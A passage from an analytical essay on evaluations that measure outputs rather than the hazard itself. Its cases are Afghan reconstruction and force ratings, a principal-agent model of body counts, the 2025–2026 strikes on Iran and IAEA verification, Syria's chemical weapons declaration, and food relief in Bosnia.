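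An evaluation can also measure outcomes without measuring the hazard. A Defense Department task force spent at least $675 million on business development meant to promote stability. It commissioned a $3.4 million study of its impact, which forecast how much its projects would add to Afghanistan's economy but did not examine stability. Some of the forecasts relied on mining contracts that the Afghan government approved late and then cancelled.

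### Rating the Afghan forces

The largest share of the reconstruction money went to the Afghan army and police. The hazard was that the Taliban would defeat them once foreign troops left. For sixteen years, the coalition tried to rate how ready the Afghan forces were.

The first rating system, introduced in 2005, sorted battalions into four groups by how much foreign support they needed. It relied on figures for personnel and equipment. According to SIGAR, it missed leadership, corruption and motivation, all of which affect whether soldiers use their equipment in a fight. Units with the same rating differed greatly in ability, and many soon dropped at least one level.

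A new system in 2010 added advisers' opinions of leadership and morale. But many advisers had no training in how to apply the ratings, and the system changed twice more that year. A third version, in 2013, was closer to the hazard because it was meant to assess whether units could use their people and equipment in combat. In 2015, however, the coalition had far fewer troops on the ground and began rating only headquarters, so the new reports did not cover the units that did most of the fighting.

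All these systems also faced a problem that better data would not have solved. American forces provided air support, medical evacuation and other help that Afghan units could not provide for themselves. An adviser could watch a battalion fight well with this help and still not know how it would fight without it. Asking the adviser to estimate the battalion's dependence was reasonable, but the estimate was a forecast about conditions nobody had observed.

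Outside analysts did somewhat better by asking a broader question. In 2014 CNA, a research organisation under contract to the Defense Department, assessed the likely strength of the Taliban as well as the current abilities of the Afghan forces. It warned that the insurgency would become a greater threat between 2015 and 2018. The Taliban captured the city of Kunduz in 2015. In August 2021, a month after SIGAR published its study, they took Kabul as the last American troops were leaving. The collapse showed how much depended on conditions that the ratings could not measure. It also had political causes, so it doesn't prove that any particular rating was wrong.

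The contracts for advisers at the defence and interior ministries had almost no measure of effect. The Defense Department awarded DynCorp at least $1.62 billion of this work from 2010. SIGAR found that the contracts required the company to "provide advisors and mentors" and to give advice and mentoring, but set no measurable standards, so DynCorp could have complied in full without any change in the ministries.

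### Who controlled the districts

Some military metrics came much closer to measuring the hazard itself. For several years Resolute Support, the NATO-led mission, estimated who controlled each Afghan district. Its evaluators considered security, governance, infrastructure, the economy and communications. They placed districts in five categories, from insurgent control to government control, and then calculated how many districts, how much land and how many people each side controlled.

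This measure of effectiveness could still mislead. SIGAR points out that Kabul stayed under government control while violence there became very high. If people fled contested areas for the cities, the population under government control increased because the war was going badly. The coloured maps also hid differences within districts. The Taliban might hold most of a district's land while the government held the town where most people lived.

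SIGAR considers district control a useful metric, since holding territory and population is a basic aim in war. In early 2019, Resolute Support told SIGAR that it had stopped assessing district control because the assessments were "of limited decision-making value" to its commander. Other data at the time pointed to worsening security, which makes the timing look suspicious, but the stated reason may have been sincere because a commander has other sources of information. Congress and the public had fewer, and they lost one of the few figures that could have contradicted reports of progress. The Defense Department still used territorial control as evidence when it was favorable. In July 2020, it cited the fact that the Taliban had captured no provincial capitals as a sign of progress.

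### Good news for superiors

In Afghanistan, the people who read military assessments often decided budgets, troop numbers or promotions. US doctrine makes commanders responsible for operation assessment, the continuing review of whether a campaign is working, and they can choose its method and timing to fit their goals. This is sensible when the assessment is meant to help them decide what to do next, but much riskier when their superiors also use it to judge their performance.

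SIGAR concludes that pressure to show gains discouraged candid assessment and often led to selective or overly positive reporting. A former senior military official said that operational commanders and policymakers in Washington each put their own twist on intelligence as it moved upwards. An evaluation contractor described a "conscious bias for positive news" and said it was difficult to present results that funders did not want to hear. A former USAID evaluation expert said the pressure for promising metrics was so strong that some people refused to work in Afghanistan.

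In March 2011, Petraeus told Congress that investments in Afghan leaders, literacy and institutions had significantly benefited the security forces. Lieutenant Colonel Daniel Davis, who had spent a year there talking to American and Afghan troops, wrote in 2012 that conditions on the ground bore no resemblance to such statements. He described a province where the police rarely left their checkpoints and the Taliban moved freely.

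Telling a commander's story sometimes meant giving bad news. General Stanley McChrystal's 2009 assessment, written soon after he took command, was bleak about the state of the war and the government's corruption, but it argued that success was achievable with a new strategy and more resources. Someone leaked it to the press, apparently to influence a pending decision on troop numbers. Rory Stewart, a British politician and former diplomat quoted by SIGAR, saw the same pattern in every new general from 2002 to 2011. Each suggested that he had inherited a dismal situation from a predecessor with the wrong strategy or resources, and that he now had what he needed for a decisive year.

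Much of this evidence comes from interviews, often with unnamed people, and it cannot show what share of assessments were distorted. It does show that the pressure was real and that people at several levels and in several agencies felt it.

### Why leaders choose the narrow target

Some reasons for choosing a narrow target are respectable. A contractor controls whether it trains a hundred teachers but not whether the country is at peace, so judging it by the training can seem fair. One university project in Afghanistan planned to send lecturers to the United States for advanced degrees. American policy changes then made visas almost impossible to get, but evaluators still criticised the project for its poor results. After an experience like that, a contractor will naturally prefer targets it can meet by its own efforts.

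Narrow targets also let a small staff keep track of many projects. One local-government programme had 608 subprojects in 22 provinces, more than any official could have visited, and the checklist for one monthly invoice potentially covered 214 of them.

Leaders who want to win may still have good reason to choose a metric that misdirects their officers. *Performance measurement in military operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2015) explores this possibility with a *principal-agent model*, a standard tool in economics for situations where one party relies on another whose efforts it can't fully observe. The principal is the leadership, and the agent is the military organisation that does the fighting. The principal must choose among imperfect metrics while uncertain about what kind of agent it has and what kind of war it is in. Each metric gives the principal information about the war and also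 gives the agent an incentive, because the agent knows that superiors are watching the number. A metric can be good for one of these purposes and bad for the other.

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how this can go wrong. A commander has ten battalions and faces 3,000 enemy fighters. A battalion that hunts the enemy kills 20 fighters a month. A battalion that guards villages kills only 5. The enemy may be one of two kinds:

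- An army with *limited reserves* gets 100 replacements a month, whatever the battalions do.
- An insurgency with *village recruits* gains 250 fighters a month, but each battalion on guard prevents 25 of them from joining.

| | Kills per month | Monthly change if reserves are limited | Monthly change if recruits come from villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten battalions hunt | 200 | −100 | +50 |
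| All ten guard villages | 50 | +50 | −50 |

1. *The leaders choose a metric.* They think the two kinds of enemy are equally likely. Moving a battalion from hunting to guarding loses 15 kills for certain and has a 50% chance of preventing 25 recruits, which is worth 12.5 on average. Hunting looks better, so they decide to judge the commander by kills. The kill count also exposes a lazy commander quickly, whereas surveys of village safety would be slow and unreliable. They would prefer guarding only if they were more than 60% sure that the recruits came from villages.

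2. *The commander responds.* From the field, the commander can see where the recruits come from. One who cared only about winning would hunt an enemy with limited reserves and guard the villages against an insurgency. One who wants promotion hunts in both cases.

3. *The leaders read the result.* The ambitious commander reports 200 kills a month in either kind of war, so the number tells them nothing about which kind it is, and they should stay at 50%. But suppose they take the high count as proof that the strategy is working and assume 100 replacements a month. After a year they will believe that the enemy has 1,800 fighters left and that victory is 18 months away. If the recruits come from villages, the enemy actually has 3,600.

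4. *The war continues.* The leaders see no reason to change a strategy that seems to be succeeding. Guarding the villages would have ended this war in five years. Hunting never ends it, because the enemy grows every month.

The commander in this example did not falsify anything, and the leaders chose a reasonable metric given what they knew. Their mistake was to forget, when they read the number, that they had given the commander a reason to produce it. Because they rewarded the count, they could not use it to tell which kind of war they were fighting. If the commander had simply tried to win, the count would have been 200 in one kind of war and 50 in the other.

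Blanken and Lepore identify conditions under which the two kinds of uncertainty lead a principal to choose a metric that encourages the agent to behave harmfully. Such a metric can produce over-optimistic assessments and prolong a war. They contrast the Second World War with the war in Vietnam. In Europe after the Normandy landings of 1944, Allied leaders could follow the front line on a map. A general could not easily improve that metric without doing what the leaders wanted, because defeating Germany consisted mostly of pushing the line towards Berlin.

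In South Vietnam, American commanders pursued attrition, which meant trying to kill communist fighters faster than the other side could replace them. The *body count* of enemy dead became a leading measure of progress. Officers knew that high counts helped their careers. Some inflated the numbers, and troops sometimes counted dead civilians as enemy fighters. Honest reporting would have fixed this falsification, but even an accurate count would have given little information about how many new fighters were arriving from North Vietnam and from southern villages. Using body counts to measure progress also gave units a reason to look for battles instead of protecting people.

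An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, attributes the optimism to self-deception. It argues that armed forces have overestimated their own abilities and performance in conflicts from the world wars to Afghanistan, and that they do so across ranks, services and nations. If so, better metrics would help less than the incentive model suggests, because people would misread those too. The essay also complicates the contrast with the Second World War, when a clear front line did not prevent wishful thinking. The two explanations are compatible, since incentives may produce flattering numbers and wishful thinking may then lead leaders to trust them.

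### Three related ideas

Blanken and Lepore's argument is related to several ideas from economics and psychology. One is *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. In the example, the regularity was that a high kill count meant an enemy with limited reserves, and it broke down when the leaders rewarded kills.

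In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that when decision-makers rely heavily on a social indicator, people corrupt the indicator and distort the activity it is supposed to track. This is known as *Campbell's law*. The body count had both problems. Some officers reported false numbers, and others changed how they fought to raise the real count.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding measured performance can do harm even when the measurements are accurate. In their model, a worker has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If the employer rewards the easily measured tasks, the worker shifts effort to them from the rest. When the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage and not reward performance on any task.

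The same logic applies to how people who oversee projects spend their time. Staff on one USAID project told SIGAR that the project produced about 12,000 pages of documents a month, which left no time to examine the evaluation data. Officials who must complete paperwork but are not required to check whether a programme works will spend most of their time on the paperwork.

But none of the three ideas fully explains the Afghan cases. The IDEA-NEW project dropped its poppy indicators, so there was no poppy figure to manipulate. Inspectors of Kandahar's power lines may have faced no temptation. SIGAR's simpler explanation, that metrics often reflected what was easy to measure instead of what was most relevant, probably accounts for more of these cases than any theory of incentives does.

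### Is counting tasks the honest choice?

People who ran these programmes could reply that the critics are asking for the impossible, because effects in war take years to appear, experts disagree about what progress looks like, and nobody can tell whether a new road, a new battalion or a bad harvest caused a fall in violence. On this view, a count of finished projects is at least accurate, while an evaluator who claims to have measured the effect on an insurgency is guessing.

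The point about delay has some merit for the Kandahar projects, because an unfinished power line delivers no electricity. By 2017, three of the fund's power projects were nearly five years behind schedule. But the Defense Department used the argument inconsistently. In 2012, replying to a critical audit, it insisted that benefits against the insurgency began as soon as local people heard about a project and saw construction start. In 2017 it told the inspectors that they could not assess the main impact until the projects were complete. If the 2012 claim was right, opinion surveys could have been used to check for an effect within months. SIGAR accepts that waiting can be appropriate when the goal is long-term development, but not when the theory behind a project predicts early results.

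The difficulty of assigning credit is a much better defence, as the Commander's Emergency Response Program shows. It spent $2.3 billion between 2004 and 2020 and became one of the most studied programmes of the war. A 2017 review of 19 studies on aid and violence, six of them about this programme, concluded that the evidence for aid reducing violence in conflict zones was "not strong". The Defense Department also paid for a study by RAND, a research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 197 people who had carried out projects and compared places that had projects with similar places that did not. Small and medium-sized projects were associated with more fighting in the year they took place and fewer enemy attacks in the year after.

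RAND's researchers did not claim that the projects caused the change. Officers funded projects in places where they were also patrolling and fighting, so the spending might only have reflected where the military was most active. The researchers concluded that statistics could not credibly separate the programme's impact from that of the wider military effort. The data on violence also had faults, because units under frequent attack may have stopped recording every incident, which would make the most violent places look calmer than they were.

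Evaluators often could not credit a particular programme with a particular effect, but they did not need to do so to find out whether the hazard remained. Attacks, casualties and the loss of districts all indicated a strong insurgency, whoever was to blame. When McChrystal took command in 2009, his staff showed him slides on Taliban attacks, roadside bombs and the quality of local government. The slides could not have shown which projects had failed, but according to the journalist Rajiv Chandrasekaran, whom SIGAR cites, they made it obvious that the coalition was losing.

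Evaluators could sometimes test a programme's effect directly, even in very dangerous places. Mercy Corps, an aid organisation, ran job training for young people in Helmand, one of Afghanistan's most violent provinces, and surveyed their attitudes to political violence. A study it published in 2015 found that the training greatly improved participants' economic prospects but had almost no effect on the political attitudes that researchers associate with violence. Counting graduates, or even their jobs, would have made the programme look like a success against the insurgency. The finding is not conclusive, because the surveys measured attitudes rather than fighting, but it is much better evidence than a count of graduates or jobs.

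Officials can honestly report a count of finished tasks as long as they present it only as a count. An officer could have reported accurately that the military had built a clinic and did not know whether the clinic had weakened the Taliban. Senior officials instead told Congress that the Commander's Emergency Response Program was defeating extremism. In 2008 Admiral Michael Mullen, then the highest-ranking American officer, said that in most cases it had proved more valuable than bullets or bombs. Such statements treated a record of spending and building as evidence that the programme worked. A senior civil affairs officer told SIGAR that his division's staff regularly called the programme a great tool for stabilization, "but we never knew if it was true."

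The programme's 2012 rules barred officers from carrying out a project if they could not work out how to measure its effectiveness, but the programme was less strict in practice. If officers had followed the rules, they would probably have cancelled most of the programme, including clinics and wells that were worth building for the people who used them. They could reasonably have built those anyway as humanitarian aid, without claiming that the projects were helping to win the war.

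## Part removed and whole remaining in weapons programmes

Governments bomb weapons plants and destroy stockpiles to stop another state from making or using a weapon. Photographs can confirm that a plant is in ruins, and inspectors can confirm that a stockpile is gone. Even when correct, neither finding rules out a second plant or a hidden stockpile. A measure of effectiveness would have to show that the other state is now further from having a usable weapon.

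### What makes up a weapons programme

A nuclear weapons programme has facilities, material, equipment, knowledge and intent. The material is usually uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and centrifuges raise that share by spinning the uranium as a gas. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235. Each kind of assessment can observe only some of the five parts:

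| Part | Aerial and satellite images | Inspectors with access | Intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Buildings, craters, tunnel entrances, surface repairs | The inside of declared sites, and other sites if the state allows it | Possibly hidden sites |
| Material | Almost nothing, except vehicles near a store | The amount and enrichment of what the state presents | Indirect signs of movement |
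| Equipment | Very little once it is indoors | Machines in declared plants, and workshops if the state allows it | Purchases and shipments |
| Knowledge | Nothing | Some, through documents and interviews | Some, through informants |
| Intent | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | Sometimes, though leaders can change their minds |

Even inspectors with good access start from a list that the state has given them, called a declaration. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, therefore checks whether the declaration is both correct and complete. Inspectors can check that it is correct by measuring what is on the list, but to check that it is complete they have to search for things that are not on it.

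Many states have accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021, which limited what inspectors could verify even before Iran was bombed. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the agency's board, the agency cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material until Iran applies the protocol again.

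### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The main enrichment plants were at Fordow and Natanz. At Isfahan, Iran converted uranium into other chemical forms and stored some of its enriched uranium in tunnels. President Donald Trump announced that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's key enrichment facilities. He also made the much larger claim that they had obliterated the nuclear programme (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, 2026).

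When American military analysts assess battle damage, they first judge the physical damage, then whether the target can still function, and finally how its loss affects the larger system. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described only the physical damage. He told reporters that early assessments indicated extremely severe damage at all three sites and that a final assessment would take time.

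Other officials estimated how long the strikes had delayed Iran. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a few months, with low confidence, in a preliminary assessment that the press obtained within days. In early July a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at one to two years. Photographs of craters could not settle the disagreement, because the delay also depended on how many centrifuges Iran had elsewhere, whether it could reach its uranium and how hard it would try.

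The choice of targets also limited what even a perfect strike could achieve. CNN reported that Caine had told senators the bombers did not use their largest bombs at Isfahan because the tunnels were too deep. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, said after a classified briefing that removing the enriched uranium had not been the mission. If he was right, the aircrews could have hit every target and still left the material closest to weapons grade untouched.

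### What the inspectors could and could not confirm

Before the strikes, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency estimated the rest. By the agency's measure, the total would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Iran also had about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium in the gaseous compound that centrifuges use.

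Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, but Iran has not let them into any of the bombed sites. The agency calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge", meaning that its inspectors can no longer connect the material they last measured with whatever is there now. If they returned, they would have to measure what they found and explain any difference from the old records, including uranium that might be under rubble.

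For a while, the problem was mostly confined to the bombed sites. The Los Angeles Times article *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that by late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a new war against Iran, and the agency stopped its inspections again. Since then, Iran has admitted inspectors only to the Bushehr nuclear power station.

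Iran has declared four enrichment plants, including one at Isfahan that inspectors have never visited. Iran told the IAEA about this plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to go there the next day, but the bombing began. Iran later wrote that the plant had been attacked but did not say whether it had contained nuclear material. The Institute for Science and International Security infers in its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) that the plant is inside the Isfahan tunnel complex, which would put it close to the stored uranium. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026).

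The agency reported on 13 November 2026 that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material from peaceful uses. At a board meeting the following week, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

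The bombing ended the inspections, and Iran has since refused to let most of them resume, although the agency insists that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement. Iran's security concern has some basis, since an attacker could use a list of declared sites to choose targets. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, describes the strikes as a major blow both to Iran's programme and to the system for verifying it. The strikes damaged part of the programme and made it much harder to assess the remaining hazard.

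### Unverified does not mean persisting

The IAEA's figure of 440.9 kg for Iran's missing uranium is an estimate for the day the bombing began. In June 2026 the agency stated that it could not provide any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. News reports often treat the estimate as a recent count. Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* (2026), for example, attributes to the IAEA the claim that Iran "has" 440.9 kg.

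It is reasonable to think that most of the uranium survived, as the agency and Western governments believed in February 2026. In June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, described a "widespread impression" that the stockpile had not moved, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, but they cannot show whether the vehicles were there to move uranium, clear rubble or strengthen the entrance.

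The agency's inability to rule out diversion is also not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, makes this point in the introduction to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), its partly condensed Persian version of the November report. The site may have an interest in saying so, but the point is correct.

The strikes therefore probably meet the four conditions for an evaluation that passes while the hazard remains, at least where officials judged success by the damage to buildings. They should not be listed as a confirmed case, because the uranium's survival is only probable, and the condition of the uninspected plant and the number of centrifuges Iran kept elsewhere are unknown.

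### The case for the strikes

Defenders of the strikes can argue that the uranium, even if it remains, is much less dangerous without the machines to enrich it further. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security calculated that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants. Iranian officials have also said that enrichment stopped because of the damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Rauf adds that satellite images show the destruction of facilities for making uranium metal, which bomb-makers need for a weapon's core.

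Later evidence also supports the defenders. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, told Congress in written testimony in 2026 that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that Grossi told the UN Security Council on 27 October that the agency had not identified any repair or reconstruction at the damaged facilities. So the risk may have fallen even if the uranium survived.

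How far the risk fell depends on how much equipment Iran would still need to enrich uranium for a weapon. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in *separative work units*. The IAEA's benchmark for one weapon is 25 kg of uranium-235. Producing that much at 90% enrichment takes roughly 5,000 units from natural uranium, but only about 60 from uranium already enriched to 60%, if the process leaves waste at 20%. If an advanced centrifuge does five units of work a year, about 170 of them could do the 60 units in four weeks. That is less than 1% of the number put out of action. This rough calculation leaves out the time needed to install the machines and build a bomb.

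The missing equipment therefore matters almost as much as the missing uranium. The IAEA has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and cannot tell how many centrifuges Iran has. Despite its finding about the bombed plants, the Institute for Science and International Security warned that Iran might rebuild its centrifuge programme in a tunnel complex called Pickaxe Mountain.

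The lack of visible repairs is good evidence that Iran has not rebuilt its large plants, because satellites would probably have detected the work. It is much weaker evidence against there being a few hundred centrifuges in a tunnel, since the images might look the same with or without them. Grossi warned the Security Council that the lack of visible repairs is no substitute for physical access, according to Fakti's *IAEA*.

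The risk also depends on whether Iran's leaders decide to build a weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the strikes they had a 10% chance of trying and a 90% chance of succeeding if they tried, which made the overall chance of a weapon 9%. If the strikes cut the chance of success to 30%, they reduced the risk unless the chance of trying rose to 30% or more. The loss of inspections complicates this comparison, because frequent visits would probably have given other governments some warning of an attempt and time to stop it.

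Trump justified the 2026 war partly as a way to stop Iran getting a nuclear weapon. Grossi's finding weakens any claim that Iran had been rebuilding the damaged plants, but the surviving uranium could be a concern even without rebuilding. An agreement might have dealt with the uranium more directly. According to Tabnak's version of the November report, Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026 under which a final agreement would settle what happened to the enriched uranium, including by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later Trump declared the memorandum over.

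### Osirak and the effect of bombing on intent

Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq is the best-known case of an attack that may have strengthened a government's desire for nuclear weapons. On 7 June, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to produce plutonium. Reports that the raid had succeeded were correct about the damage to the reactor.

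Scholars disagree about the raid's effect on the rest of the programme. In *Osirak and the Counter-Proliferation Puzzle* (2016), Uri Sadot argues that the raid delayed Iraq, partly because foreign suppliers became less willing to help. Richard Betts argues in *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006) that there is no good evidence of a delay and that the raid may have sped Iraq up. Using Iraqi sources that became available after 2003, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also led it to start a secret weapons programme.

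Braut-Hegghammer's account seems the most convincing because it explains why both sides can find evidence for their view. Iraq became more determined even though it lost capacity. The case shows that the condition of the reactor was a poor guide to the condition of the programme. It does not show that bombing always backfires, since nobody can know what Saddam Hussein would have done with a working reactor.

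Inspections in Iraq also missed undeclared work. During the 1980s the IAEA checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in place, while Iraq was working on enrichment in undeclared buildings, some on the same site as the declared facilities. Inspectors uncovered this work only after the 1991 Gulf War, and the discovery led to the Additional Protocol.

### Syria's declared stockpile

In Syria, later evidence confirmed that part of the chemical weapons hazard had remained. Rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. Under threat of American air strikes, Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty banning such weapons. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It also claimed to have chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to WTOP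 News' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

Inspectors compared the chemicals at the declared sites with Syria's list. Syrian forces then took most of them to the port of Latakia, and foreign ships carried them abroad. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea, and commercial plants in several countries destroyed the rest. The last shipment left Syria in June 2014, and in January 2016 the OPCW announced that all of the declared stockpile had been destroyed.

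Each check began with Syria's declaration, so if Syria had left a bomb off the list, nobody at the port or the destruction plant would have noticed it was missing. The process also did little about chlorine, which Syria could legally keep for purposes such as water treatment. OPCW investigators found that chlorine had been used as a weapon in several villages in 2014, while the removal was under way.

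The OPCW knew that Syria's declaration might be incomplete. In 2014 it set up a team to examine the declaration, and the team soon found traces of nerve agents that Syria could not adequately explain. Syria amended its declaration many times. By the time Assad fell in December 2024, the team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. The inspectors told governments throughout this period that they could not consider the declaration accurate and complete.

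Investigators also concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin in 2017, at Ltamenah in March and at Khan Shaykhun in April. Those attacks showed that the government still had sarin or could make more, but not how much of the original arsenal it had hidden.

Inspectors correctly confirmed the destruction of the stockpile Syria had declared, but the declaration was false because it left out other weapons. Better supervision of the destruction would not have revealed them. Inspectors needed access to undeclared sites and a government willing to help them.

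American officials did not consistently limit their claims to Syria's declared stockpile. In July 2014 John Kerry, the secretary of state, said in a television interview that the deal had got "100 percent" of the chemical weapons out. The following month President Barack Obama welcomed the elimination of the declared stockpile in a written statement that also mentioned omissions and discrepancies in the declaration. In January 2017 his national security adviser, Susan Rice, told a radio interviewer that Syria had "voluntarily and verifiably" given up its stockpile. After the attack on Khan Shaykhun less than three months later, Antony Blinken, a former deputy secretary of state, said the Obama administration had always known it had not got everything.

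The written statement included the qualification, but officials left it out of the interviews, which probably reached far more people. They did have a real achievement to describe. Air strikes could hardly have removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals safely, and Assad could no longer use what the mission had destroyed. That supports the claim that the deal reduced the risk, but not that it removed the whole arsenal.

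The change of government gave inspectors much better access. In May 2026 they visited "high-priority undeclared locations" and found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets at several of them, along with thousands of pages of documents. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those dropped on Ltamenah and 25 munitions like those fired at Ghouta, according to Arab 48's *سورية* (2026). Syrian teams also found ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the findings a "momentous discovery", according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

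The finds confirm that the declaration was incomplete, but they do not show how much is still missing. The OPCW has said it has reason to believe that Syria has about 100 sites beyond the 26 it declared. In September, the Syrian state news agency reported that Syria was working with inspectors to destroy the newly found weapons (Hammoud, 2026, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*). In November, the agency reported that the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, had praised the country's cooperation (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Cooperation makes a full search possible, but inspectors still have to do it before they can say the weapons are gone.

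## Relief delivered and people still in danger

Aid agencies in a war work among people who face several dangers at once. A family in a besieged town may run out of food, and soldiers may also shell its house or force it to leave. *Relief* is the food, water, medicine and shelter that people need to stay alive. *Protection* is safety from attack, expulsion and similar abuse, and the work of securing it. An agency can deliver relief by truck, but to protect people it has to persuade armed men to leave them alone, help them get away, or rely on someone strong enough to stop the attackers.

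Protecting people is a smaller task than removing the root causes of a war. Ending the war in Bosnia required settling who would govern which territory. A bus that took a family out of a village before soldiers arrived would have protected that family even while the territorial dispute continued.

### How evaluators judge relief

Most evaluations of aid use criteria that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, drew up in 1991. The original criteria were relevance, effectiveness, efficiency, impact and sustainability, and the OECD added coherence in 2019. Guides for humanitarian work also include coverage, meaning whether aid reached everyone who needed it, and connectedness, meaning whether emergency work took longer-term problems into account.

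An evaluator could raise protection under several of these headings, for example by asking how relevant flour was to people soldiers were about to expel, but the list does not require it. Effectiveness usually means how far a programme achieved its own objectives, so a programme to prevent hunger can count as fully effective in a town where snipers kill people every day.

The usual metrics respond to violence in different ways:

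| Metric | What it measures | If soldiers expel people from their homes |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes delivered | Output | May rise, because more people need food |
| People reached | Output | May rise, for the same reason |
| Malnutrition | Outcome, for hunger | May barely change if food still arrives |
| Deaths from all causes | Outcome, for hunger and violence | Rises if the soldiers also kill |

The number of people reached is the most misleading of the four. In the former Yugoslavia, the number of people receiving aid grew from 500,000 in December 1991 to just over 3 million a year later. The agencies had expanded their work impressively, but largely because the war had spread to Bosnia and armed groups were driving people from their homes.

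### Feeding Bosnia

The war in Bosnia lasted from April 1992 to late 1995. Bosnian Serb forces fought the mainly Muslim government throughout, and Bosnian Croat forces fought it for part of the war. After two missions to the region, Geiger (1994) wrote in *Sarajevo* that the war was special because its "central purpose is a crime", the forced deportation of whole populations, commonly known as ethnic cleansing.

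The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, led the relief operation. From late 1992 the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, brought most of the food to depots outside Bosnia, and UNHCR took it across the front lines. The two agencies later evaluated the operation together, and WFP (1998) presented the results to its executive board. The evaluators had to assess the relevance, timeliness, efficiency and effects of the food aid, and explain what had helped or hindered the operation in reaching people and preventing hunger.

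They reported that donors had provided over 1.14 million tonnes of food to the former Yugoslavia by September 1997, at a cost of about $710 million. The operation reached an average of 2.6 million people a year, most of them in Bosnia, where about 80% of the population received food from it at some point. The main finding was that there had been no widespread hunger or malnutrition. Young (2001) concludes that relief from UNHCR and the Red Cross "unquestionably saved many lives".

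That conclusion seems right, but "no widespread hunger" is a generous summary. The agencies were judging their own work and, according to the evaluation itself, had only rudimentary data. Mark Duffield, a British academic who visited in January 1994, reported that in some places UNHCR could deliver only about 20% of the estimated need. By then, according to an American study of the airdrops, most people receiving relief were underweight.

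Accounts differ even on where hunger occurred. The board paper says that airdrops were particularly successful in preventing hunger only in Bihac, a besieged area in the north-west. But a summary of the same evaluation, Field Exchange's *WFP intervention in Bosnia Herzegovina '92*, says that Bihac was the only place where airdrops could not prevent it. The summary is more plausible, because aircraft supplied Bihac on only nine days, in August 1994, and by the following January the area was receiving 15% of the minimum food it needed.

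Food that crossed the border did not always reach civilians, and some of what did was inedible. In *Starvation*, Vihervuori describes Serb fighters outside Sarajevo unloading goods from a private convoy. Their commander said he had orders to take 30% of all aid, and UNHCR often let them take the same share of its supplies. A Bosnian survivor writing in UntoldMag recalls often having to throw away half of a grain or rice ration because it was full of dirt and dead insects.

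### Food from the air

From February 1993 to August 1994, American, French and German aircraft dropped supplies on twelve besieged areas. Lidy, Arthur and colleagues (1999) reviewed the operation for the US Defense Department in *Bosnia Air Drop Study* and counted 2,735 flights and about 18,000 tonnes of supplies. The drops met roughly 3% of Bosnia's estimated need for food aid, which was 532,000 tonnes between February 1993 and April 1994.

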